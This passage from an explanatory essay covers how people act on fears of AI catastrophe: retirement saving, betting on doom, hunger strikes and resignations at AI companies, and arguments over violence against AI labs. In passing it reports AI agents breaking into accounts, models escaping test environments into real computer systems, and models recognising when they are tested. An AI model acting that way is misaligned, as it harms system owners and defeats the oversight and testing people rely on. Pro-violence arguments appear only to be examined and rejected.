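The figure in the last row is lower only because the money has less time to grow. The yearly risk at which spending becomes worthwhile is still about 3.8 per cent.

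Americans who change their minds about saving can also empty a retirement account within about a week, for a 10 per cent penalty plus the tax they owe, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. An account growing at 4 per cent a year makes up for the penalty in about three years. This option makes saving less of a sacrifice for anyone who expects some warning, but it doesn't help someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone without any.

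AI could also make savings useless without hurting anybody. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that people should not worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter." He expects AI and robots to end scarcity (Fortune, 2026). The economist Schrager (2026) is also optimistic about AI, but replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that it cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. Musk's future counts the same as extinction in the break-even calculation, because a saved dollar buys nothing extra in either. Somebody who gives each a 40 per cent chance reaches a total of 80 per cent, which is past the 75 per cent line, although neither chance would be enough alone.

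In a third kind of future, AI does most of the work and wages collapse, so people live on what they own. Savings would then matter more than they do now. One person replying to Annapurna mentions the fear of a "permanent underclass" of people without capital. If the person with two 40 per cent estimates thinks a dollar would be worth twice as much in the remaining 20 per cent of futures, saving is again the better choice. These estimates are little better than guesses, and small changes to them reverse the answer.

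### Planning for the world to continue

Mowshowitz thinks AI would very likely destroy everything of value if people built a fully general version reasonably soon. He still advises worried readers to save most of what they would have saved otherwise. He advises against taking on debts they don't intend to repay, except a mortgage, and supports having children. He would not hide the danger from his own children, but sees no point in dwelling on the chance that they won't grow up.

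Mowshowitz's main reason for preparing for an ordinary future is that people can be right about the danger but wrong about the date. Even if they expect catastrophe within ten years, that is long enough for debts or a neglected career to cause problems. Being unprepared is also stressful and worries loved ones. He expects living for pleasure to feel empty within a year or so, though he accepts that others may differ.

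He also argues that people who would be ruined if the world continued may find it hard to admit that they were wrong. This seems to be his most important reason, because it concerns people's judgment as well as their welfare. Someone who has spent their pension has a motive to keep believing that the catastrophe is coming, because otherwise they have made a terrible mistake. Keeping the pension makes it easier to assess new evidence fairly.

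An Anthropic employee who had moved across the Pacific in 2021 to join the company gave similar advice in Yanni's discussion. Saving for retirement isn't very expensive, the employee wrote, while guessing wrong could do a lot of harm. The employee applied the same reasoning to other things on Yanni's list, such as taking up smoking or giving up sunscreen. The only change the employee recommended was spending more time with family and friends.

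People who expect superintelligence within a few years can give a better reason to stop saving than their p(doom). A pension is only worth having if powerful AI is slow to arrive, and they think that is unlikely. In early 2024, after a week of striking AI releases, an Australian wrote that they regretted every dollar they had put into a pension. Their middle estimate of when powerful AI would arrive had moved a little, but the bigger change was that they no longer took the slow scenarios seriously.

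A short pause in saving also costs little. Someone who plans to save the same amount every year for 35 years at 4 per cent, but skips the first two years, ends up with about 10 per cent less. Skipping the first five years reduces the final sum by about 24 per cent, and skipping the first ten by about 43 per cent. A person who expects everything to be decided by the end of 2028 could stop now and start again in 2029 if life was still normal. This is a reasonable plan for anyone who will keep to it, but people who expect a catastrophe soon may, in 2029, expect one by 2031 and put off saving again.

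One reply to Annapurna argued that even someone with an 80 per cent chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20 per cent. That is true, but the plan need not include saving this year. If $1,000 saved now would grow to $3,950, a 20 per cent chance of collecting it is worth about $790 on the simplest assumptions, so spending the $1,000 is slightly better. Saving is better if the employer matches the contribution, or if the person would be poor without the savings.

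*Rational retirement plans* argues that short timelines justify saving less for retirement, but probably not saving nothing. It also suggests building up money that a worried person could use to leave a job and work on alignment for a few years, or to pay someone else to do so. For employees whose estimates are near the break-even point, the cheapest compromise is probably to contribute just enough to get the full employer match and keep the rest of their savings accessible.

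### Why it is hard to bet on doom

Economists such as Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged people who predict catastrophe to back their belief with money. Cowen suggests shorting the market. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. But if AI kills everyone, the short seller cannot collect or spend any profit.

Short selling could pay off before extinction if a smaller AI disaster or frightened investors drove share prices down. However, a sudden catastrophe would give prices no time to fall, and AI companies might become extremely valuable beforehand. Short sellers have to put up more money as prices rise, so someone who correctly predicted extinction in 2032 could still go bankrupt in 2029. Shorting makes sense for someone who expects a crash that people survive, but it is a poor way to act on a belief in extinction.

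Someone who bets that the world will end can benefit only by receiving the money first. In a bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. This is in effect a 13-year loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, with no repayment if the world ends. Such bets work for small sums between people who trust each other.

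Some people suggest going further than not saving, by borrowing heavily from a bank and planning never to repay. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that no bank would agree if they told it the truth, and that they won't lie to get the money. They add that people who suggest such schemes rarely understand the danger or think through what they would do if they believed in it.

Mowshowitz makes the more practical objection that a borrower who intends to repay a loan in 2033 if the world survives must set money aside now, and so gains very little. A borrower who doesn't intend to repay is relying on catastrophe arriving before the loan falls due. He notes that Yudkowsky was unsure at the time whether superintelligence would arrive very soon or closer to 2050, so a loan could easily fall due first. Mowshowitz accepts that a long fixed-rate loan could be useful to someone who expects strange times, but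 he doubts that a borrower can count on markets noticing the danger soon enough to profit.

It is fair to ask anyone who claims to be certain of doom by a particular year why they haven't bet or borrowed accordingly. The question has much less force against someone who thinks catastrophe is likely but doesn't know when, so not betting or borrowing is weak evidence that such a person is insincere.

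### The story about RAND

People who discuss these decisions often mention RAND, the American research institute where analysts planned for nuclear war. Mowshowitz writes that RAND's employees famously saved nothing for retirement because they expected to die before they could use the money. The Anthropic employee had heard that "many" of the researchers did this, but neither person gives a source.

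The story that RAND's staff didn't join the retirement plan because they expected to die first is well sourced for only two people, and as a claim about the staff in general it is lore. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, writes that he and his colleague Alain Enthoven didn't join because neither thought he would live to collect. Both were in their late twenties and were the youngest members of their department. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* repeats Ellsberg's account of his own decision and his description of the plan as "extremely generous".

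Ellsberg worked at RAND from 1958 to 1970 and died in June 2023 at 92 (RAND, 2023), 27 years past the usual retirement age. His long life does not prove he was foolish in 1958, because the world may have been lucky. But part of his fear rested on bad intelligence. He and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and he learned in 1961 that it had four.

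Ellsberg did not become more hopeful with age. In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 interview, *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, he said humanity was very unlikely to survive nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and its other dangers. He would not call people crazy for giving up and living for pleasure, but he didn't join them. At 87 he was digitizing his files and preparing the paperback of his book, still hoping to help prevent a nuclear war.

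## Why have people gone on hunger strike or quit their jobs over AI?

People who go on hunger strike over AI, or quit their jobs with a public statement, hope their sacrifice will convince others that they mean what they say. Some also hope to shame a company into changing course.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's two founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025, at age 45. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* dates his last meal to the evening before. He wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI and to use its resources to bring about an international halt. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day, he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would continue the strike until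 Amodei agreed.

Anthropic made no public response, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. His closing statement, which UnHerd (2026) quotes, described a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race that corrupt governments were protecting. He had also fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

Reichstadter's example inspired Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher who now makes films and interviews about the subject, to begin his own strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September. His one demand, made in an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was for Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging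 a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for something that would improve the world and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. Many people thought he was asking DeepMind to stop at once, which was closer to what Reichstadter wanted from Anthropic.

Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi on the third day, 7 September. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI after deciding that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, and that no technical work he did would fix it. Hassabis had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sheremet thought anyone who says such a thing should act accordingly.

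Trazzi stopped on Thursday 11 September, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Waite's article, published that day, describes him as still on strike, but it draws on an interview from his fourth day, so Trazzi's own post announcing the end is better evidence. Sheremet carried on and stopped after 16 days. Trazzi said a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the letter, but DeepMind did not respond publicly to either man.

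### Elliot Callender's strike

Callender's strike outside Anthropic began on 23 November 2026. Two reports dated 27 November described it as being in its third day, but Callender had been posting daily updates since the 23rd, so it was the fifth. TechSpot lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike.

| Condition | Who would have to give way |
|---|---|
| Every Anthropic product carries a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" | Anthropic |
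| Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
| Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States | The state or federal government |
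| Callender finds a better use of the time, such as work on improving human cognition | Nobody |
| Somebody produces a credible new framework for how agents make decisions | Nobody |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody |
| Callender's health falls below limits set in advance | Nobody |

The warning the activist demands would have to explain instrumental convergence and how long researchers have been discussing extinction. It would also have to mention a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could endanger humanity. The warning would also tell users, whose number InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) puts at about 250 million. A company may find it much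 easier to disclose a danger to investors, as the law requires, than to print it on a product it wants people to use.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days, and several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Callender reported friendly conversations with Anthropic employees. The company did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. The strike was still going when Pho reported on it on 2 December, and nobody had met any of the conditions. If Anthropic added the warning, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

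### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, most of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed that no rival would be as careful. He asked researchers at the AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

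In an interview the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he finally left because of this pressure combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said models now recognized when researchers were testing them and reasoned about it.

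Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he also said the company was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, one of the researchers who moved into independent work that autumn, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

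Critics complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to check. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted specific instances of negligence. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company and so was not really a whistleblower. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought the warning valuable but regretted that Coxon had named no project to stop and no law to pass. These criticisms are fair but limited, because Coxon was describing an incentive that he thought would lead to disaster, and there may have been no incriminating evidence to publish.

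Others doubted the danger itself. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied that Hubinger could only be talking about systems in which an ordinary program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such systems every day to write code.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, and drew about a million. Lichtenberg (2026) collected these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and concluded that the argument had hardly changed since 2023.

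Sharma's case is the most useful comparison because he left the same company only seven months earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called Coxon's departure especially striking because Anthropic had made responsible development part of its identity, but that was equally true when Sharma left. Three things had changed. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The public had also turned against data centres, mostly because of electricity bills and strain on local resources. Polls first found a majority opposed in February and March 2026, and by September 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was a bad idea. And this time, senior people still at the company said the warning was true.

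Politicians then brought the story more attention. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, had promised a bill to pause AI development.

Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an "availability cascade." People find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start from an accident of timing, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of people who saw Coxon's post is therefore no evidence that he was right or that his case was better than Sharma's.

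Coxon's personal sacrifice probably explains little of why his post spread. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but this became public in the Axios interview, when the post already had over 115 million views. Readers knew from the start that he had quit his job, but Leike and Sharma had also quit theirs.

### What a sacrifice can prove

AI companies have sometimes talked about the dangers of their own technology. Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'* that sceptics suspect them of doing so to make their products seem all-powerful. Somebody who wants to rebut this charge needs more than another statement, because a liar could easily make the same one.

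A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. Suppose an onlooker thinks a stranger who warns about AI is as likely to be insincere as sincere. Suppose also that one sincere person in 100 would fast for a month over it, but only one insincere person in 1,000. A stranger who does fast is then ten times as likely to be sincere as insincere, a probability of about 91 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a fast can be strong evidence of sincerity even if few sincere people would undertake one.

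Coxon's lost shares fit this description well. Anthropic was preparing a flotation that might value it at close to $2 trillion, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. If he really expects AI to kill everyone by 2030, the money is worth less to him than to somebody who expects to enjoy it for 40 years. That makes giving it up a better signal of sincerity, because somebody who was only pretending to believe this would mind the loss more. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would presumably fall if his warning led to strict regulation. He therefore mostly stands to lose money if people heed him, unless the sceptics are right that alarm makes AI companies look more valuable.

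One Anthropic employee considered giving away all their shares, mainly so that the company would have someone nobody could accuse of financial bias. The employee pledged half to charity instead, after deciding that the shares did not affect their judgment much. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

A sacrifice rules out some motives better than others. Fasting makes no sense as a way to earn money, but it can bring press attention and the admiration of friends in the movement. When Reichstadter's strike began, a critic on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, suggested that such acts are partly a way to show loyalty to other radicals. An observer who takes this seriously should raise the figure of one in 1,000, which weakens the evidence.

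A hunger strike or resignation can show that someone sincerely believes AI is dangerous, but a sincere belief can still be wrong. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they sincerely expected Christ to return on 22 October, which did not happen. Reichstadter's hunger strike would likewise have been just as hard if AI were harmless. Sincerity is evidence for a belief only to the extent that such people tend to be right about such things, so it matters more for Coxon, who had trained these models, than for a protester with no inside knowledge. But Hubinger and Marks know at least as much as Coxon and had said much the same without resigning, so his sacrifice added very little evidence for anyone who already believed them.

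The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has explained why people respond to sacrifices. In a 2009 paper, he argued that language let people spread beliefs they did not hold, which created a problem for anyone learning from them. Learners therefore came to look for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief they profess. For example, someone who says that a wild mushroom is safe becomes much more convincing by eating it. The display need not be a sacrifice for a true believer, since someone who thinks the mushroom is safe expects a pleasant meal.

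Henrich built a mathematical model of how beliefs spread when learners pay attention to such displays. He found that a practice that demands sacrifice can make a belief convincing to the next generation, and the belief then makes them willing to carry on the practice. He also reviewed experiments in which children copied an adult's generosity more readily than they followed an adult's advice to be generous. He cited evidence that nineteenth-century American religious communes lasted longer when they demanded more sacrifices of their members, but secular ones did not.

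Henrich used the theory mainly to explain how religions spread and endure. Religions with incompatible doctrines have all produced martyrs, so these displays can persuade people even though they don't reliably indicate that a belief is true.

A 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found evidence of the same effect outside religion. It examined a campaign for household solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63 per cent more households than organisers who had not. The organisers had chosen whether to install panels, so the keener ones might have recruited more people anyway, but follow-up experiments also supported the effect.

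The organisers had done what they were asking their neighbours to do. Coxon's resignation resembles this more closely than a hunger strike does, because he had given up his own work and was asking researchers to reconsider theirs. A hunger striker demonstrates alarm, but almost nobody in the audience is supposed to fast. If Henrich's theory carries over to AI, a resignation should influence other researchers more than a fast would. Benton's departure is consistent with that, though he may have had other reasons to leave.

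### Putting pressure on a company

A hunger striker may also want to force a particular decision. When British suffragettes refused food in prison before the First World War, the government was responsible for keeping them alive, so ministers had to either force-feed them, which appalled many people, or release them. Anthropic and DeepMind had no such duty to a person sitting outside, who was free to go home at any time.

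This puts the two aims of a strike in conflict. A fast that ends safely can still be good evidence of sincerity, but it puts little pressure on a company, which can expect the problem to go away if it waits. Before Trazzi began, an acquaintance told him that DeepMind could ignore him if he was not prepared to die. If he was, the acquaintance argued, he would be throwing away a life that could do far more good, and DeepMind should still ignore him. Callender's limits and Trazzi's decision to obey his doctors were plainly right, but they also left the companies with little reason to give in.

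What remains is the bad press that Callender mentioned, and it only hurts a company that the public blames for the striker's condition.

### Samin's objections and Trazzi's replies

Mikhail Samin, another AI safety campaigner, had spoken to Reichstadter before the 2025 strike and tried to understand the plan. While both strikes were under way, he published an appeal to the strikers to stop. He admired their courage but thought they had chosen to strike because it felt right, which he called "vibe-protesting". He wrote that hunger strikes can be powerful when there is a just demand, a wise strategy, supporters, and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. He did not think these strikes met those conditions. Trazzi replied from outside DeepMind.

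Samin first objected that a few outsiders fasting would never get AI companies to grant such demands. Trazzi answered that this applied to Reichstadter's strike but not to his own, since he was asking only for a conditional promise that fitted what Hassabis had already said about safety. Samin thought the promise would be nearly worthless because the other companies would not stop unless the US government made them. He would have asked DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone.

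Neither company gave in during the strikes, so Samin was right about the immediate result, though Trazzi's demand was modest, as he had said. When an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought he would. His answer was less than the company commitment Trazzi wanted, and there is no evidence that the strike influenced it. It also had no visible effect on the race, as Samin had predicted.

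Later events moved towards Samin's version of the demand. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies wrote a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. The employees wrote their letter after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, and that escape is a more likely cause of the letter than the hunger strike ten months earlier.

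Samin also argued that the public needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, whereas a strike shows only that somebody is very frightened. This is true of the act itself, since a costly signal proves only sincerity. But people who asked about the strike often heard the argument as well. Waite's article reports the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, along with the statement that Hassabis had signed. Trazzi also said he had spoken with sympathetic DeepMind employees, although Samin doubted that these conversations had changed anybody's mind, since some people there were already extremely worried. Coxon's resignation supports Samin more strongly. His post also contained little technical argument, but the scientists who replied to it supplied the message that Samin wanted the public to hear.

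They disagreed about publicity too. Samin said that American media rarely give hunger strikes much coverage, and that he would partly change his mind if a report with a good message went viral in the United States. Trazzi pointed to two articles in Business Insider and three interviews he had given in a single day. Futurism and The Verge also covered the strikes. This was good coverage for a protest by three people, but Coxon received far more attention a year later for a post on X.

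Samin's most serious criticism was that the strikes would marginalise the cause, because people who do not already think the danger warrants a hunger strike would see the strikers as cranks. A year later this had not visibly happened, and senators from both ends of American politics were discussing extinction. But the strikes were a very small part of that year's events, and the cause might have advanced just as far, or further, without them. Experiments on how the public reacts to protest are a better guide than the history of a single movement.

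Trazzi also had the narrower aim of supporting Reichstadter and encouraging others to join, and he had some success with this. Sheremet came from Amsterdam, and in San Francisco a 71-year-old activist, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, sat with Reichstadter and considered her own fast. Samin would have seen this as a harm. He wanted the movement to strongly presume that anyone planning to risk their life for it has made a reasoning mistake, especially when people who share their values disagree about what the sacrifice would achieve.

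Events soon supported Samin on the danger to the strikers. Trazzi had written that he was watching his health, that nearby medics were willing to help, and that he thought the strikes were relatively safe so far, but he fainted within a week of starting.

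## Does a greater danger justify a more extreme response?

Trazzi and Samin agreed that extinction would be terrible but disagreed about whether a hunger strike would make it less likely. People arguing over drastic responses often confuse the size of a danger with the usefulness of a response to it.

### Severity and effect

The simple argument for extreme measures is that worse harms justify greater sacrifices to prevent them. Extinction is about the worst harm anyone can imagine, so almost any sacrifice to prevent it can seem reasonable.

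Expected value makes the argument more exact. It is the average result of an act over all the ways it might turn out, with each result weighted by its probability. For an act meant to prevent a catastrophe,

expected value = S × Δp − C

where S is the severity of the catastrophe, Δp is the amount by which the act lowers its probability, and C is everything else the act costs, including harm to other people.

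Suppose that leaving a career to work on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the career change saves about eight lives on average, even ignoring future generations. Many people would accept a large pay cut for that. If the catastrophe could kill only a million people, the same reduction in risk would save a thousandth of a life on average, and the pay cut would look foolish. A more severe danger can therefore justify giving up more, provided that doing so helps.

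But Δp can be negative. Suppose an act has a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount through a public backlash. The expected change in the risk is

(0.30 × 0.1) − (0.01 × 0.1) = +0.029 percentage points

Counting only people alive now, that is about 2.4 million extra deaths on average. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than the deaths of everyone alive now, because it would also prevent future generations, should think the act is a thousand times worse too. To break even, the act would need a 30 per cent chance of helping, or the help would have to be 30 times as large as the harm.

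These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a real protest or attack. Still, the formula shows why arguing about p(doom) settles so little. People who put p(doom) at 95 per cent and at 10 per cent can agree about whether a blockade would help. A high p(doom) leaves more risk to remove and makes some drawbacks matter less. A criminal record, like a pension, is less important to someone who doubts there will be a future. But the victim of an attack suffers at once, so the attacker can't discount that harm in the same way.

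### Yudkowsky on lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after the attack on Altman's home. Many people thought his position was inconsistent because he wants governments to stop AI by force if necessary but wants nobody else to use force.

Yudkowsky begins with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky accepts that law rests on violence, but thinks the kind of violence matters. In a well-run state, people can learn the rules, obey them and not get shot. The force comes from a few sources, such as the country and the city. A law that takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest is unjust, but the peasant at least knows how to avoid the soldiers. People can't protect themselves from private attackers in this way, because they can't know who might attack or why.

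A private group could try to meet this standard by announcing its own rule, for instance that it would attack anyone who trained a model above a certain size. People could then predict its violence and avoid it. But if one group may do this, so may every other group with a cause, and there would soon be too many rules for anyone to learn.

A reader replying to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that states don't always use force predictably. The reader argued that Parliament's violence in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament was defending norms that Charles I had broken. Yudkowsky limits his claim to well-run states, so the example doesn't refute it, but his distinction offers less guidance to people living under a capricious government.

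His main argument against unlawful violence is that it would not prevent extinction, since the industry would replace any person or company it lost. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the scarce chips that company would have used, and Nvidia would sell as many as before. He contrasts this with causes in which partial success does some good. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station keep its carbon dioxide out of the air. But shutting down 5 per cent of AI research, he argues, would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everybody would still die, only slightly later.

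Yudkowsky then asks how certain a parent would have to be that a child had terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. The parent's certainty is irrelevant, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. In the formula, S is enormous and Δp is zero. He suspects that people assume a sufficiently terrible act must achieve something in return.

Another reader thought this comparison missed how an attacker is likely to reason. Someone might well believe that Altman is helping drive the race and that stopping him would gain time, whereas nobody believes that puppies cause cancer. The reader suggested comparing the attacker instead to a parent who kills smokers to keep a child's cancer from coming back.

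The point about time exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's case. He concedes that an interruption could delay superintelligence a little, and even a short delay is worth something to a person who hopes for a treaty, so Δp may not be exactly zero. His argument therefore also requires that violence would reduce the chance of a treaty by more than the delay would raise it, as in the backlash example. This is plausible, because a treaty requires politicians and voters in several countries to trust the people asking for it, and any delay would probably be short. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But establishing the claim would require evidence about how the public reacts to violence, which the puppies example can't provide.

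Yudkowsky also mentions that some accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, taunted AI's opponents for not being violent. He infers that the accelerationists expected violence to help their own side, since otherwise they would have been afraid of provoking it. But they may have only wanted to make their opponents look like hypocrites, so the taunts are poor evidence about what violence would do.

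### Does violence follow from the premises?

Critics are disturbed that Yudkowsky's main argument against violence is that it wouldn't work. That argument would no longer rule out violence if superintelligence depended on one irreplaceable researcher. A parent who spared the puppies only because killing them was useless would likewise be overlooking a moral reason not to kill them.

He chose this argument deliberately. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that an appeal to his own side's morals would leave some people unconvinced, so he prefers "one analysis that answers for all: It would not work." That is a sensible answer for someone who has already put morality aside, but it doesn't tell everyone else what he would say if the facts were different. One reader reports that when people on Twitter asked him whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he replied that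 he had said no such thing and linked to one of his essays from 2008.

Other people think violence does follow from the belief that AI will probably kill everyone. In the online discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, a user called ArisC argued that ethics comes from humanity, so an act that could wipe out humanity makes any discussion of ethics moot. If people won't approve of violence to prevent extinction, ArisC asked, "when do you ever sanction it?" The question is awkward for anyone who isn't a pacifist, including Yudkowsky, who would have governments destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

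The argument that people may use violence against AI companies assumes that the companies will probably kill everyone, that violence is permissible against those who would otherwise kill everyone, and that violence would stop the companies. ArisC's question supports the second assumption, but the argument also depends on the third, which Yudkowsky denies.

Most people approve of violence against an attacker when nothing else will stop the attack. A police officer who shoots a gunman in a school can see who the attacker is and what will happen otherwise, and has good reason to think the shot will end the attack. Somebody who attacked an AI researcher would be guessing about all three, and there would still be legal ways to stop the research. Ethics still applies when humanity might end, because an attack would hurt people who are alive now. Another participant in the discussion replied that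 people who think their case is an exception are "nearly always wrong".

Some sceptics argue that because belief in extinction leads to violence, the belief must be false. Yudkowsky mocks this as an appeal to consequences, and he is right, because whether a machine could kill everyone doesn't depend on what frightened people might do about it.

A milder complaint is that apocalyptic warnings can lead to violence even if the argument for violence is bad, because people act on bad arguments. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* blames increasingly dangerous rhetoric about AI for some of the violence against technology. It asks AI's leaders to be open about the risks while avoiding doomerism. Yudkowsky answers that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but that nobody could warn of a real danger if the subject were off limits whenever one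 unstable person might react badly. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, unless an honest estimate of the danger is itself apocalyptic.

### Rights and supreme emergencies

The formula includes harm to a victim in C, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Many philosophers think this misdescribes what is wrong with attacking people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. A surgeon, for example, may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. On this view, a person could believe that p(doom) was 95 per cent and that an attack would work, and still have no right to carry it out.

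Few people think rights have no limits. Nozick left open whether it is permissible to violate them to avert a "catastrophic moral horror", and human extinction would surely be one.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known attempt to say when the limits no longer apply, a situation he called a "supreme emergency". *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) summarises the doctrine as allowing a country fighting a just war to attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if this is necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. The usual example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the early 1940s. Walzer thought that Britain could claim the exemption only while it had no other means of preventing a Nazi victory. Most of the German civilian deaths from the bombing came later, when the Soviet Union and the United States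 were in the war and the emergency had passed.

Extinction would be even worse than a Nazi victory, so the danger from superintelligence easily meets Walzer's condition of disaster. Imminence is harder to establish, because informed people still disagree about whether superintelligence is one year away or twenty. Necessity is even harder to establish, because laws, treaties and peaceful protest are still available, and an act that would not avert a disaster can't be necessary to avert it. For anyone who accepts Walzer's conditions, Yudkowsky's argument that violence would fail is therefore also a moral argument against violence.

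Walzer was writing about states, and he condemned terrorism by private groups. Lund reports that critics think these positions are inconsistent, but defends Walzer by arguing that the exemption is very narrow and reflects the value he placed on political communities. Walzer later allowed that terrorism by a private group might be defensible against an imminent threat of extermination, if it had some chance of success. An attack on an AI company would not meet these conditions.

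Another difficulty is that both sides can claim an emergency. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could also invoke supreme emergency. An AI company might similarly argue that it must cut corners to stop a less careful rival from building superintelligence first. Anyone who wants an exemption for campaigners has to explain why the company shouldn't get one too.

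In *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Coleman (2015) doubts that a supreme emergency needs special rules. He argues that people already understand well enough when widespread violations of rights can be justified, and that a supreme emergency is just an important example of such a case. If so, a person facing extinction should ask the usual questions about whether a harmful act is necessary and proportionate, using much larger numbers.

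Walzer's separate test for striking first is relevant to Yudkowsky's airstrikes because states would carry them out. *Just and Unjust Wars* allows a first strike when an enemy clearly intends to injure, is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. A country building a rogue data center would be making preparations, and on Yudkowsky's view waiting could be fatal, but the country need not intend to injure anyone. Supporters of the airstrikes therefore need a principle that lets a state attack another for extreme recklessness. Such a principle has some support in the way police stop drunk drivers who mean no harm, but the *analogy* is weaker between states because they don't live under a shared law as drivers and police do.

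### Why people should distrust their own exceptions

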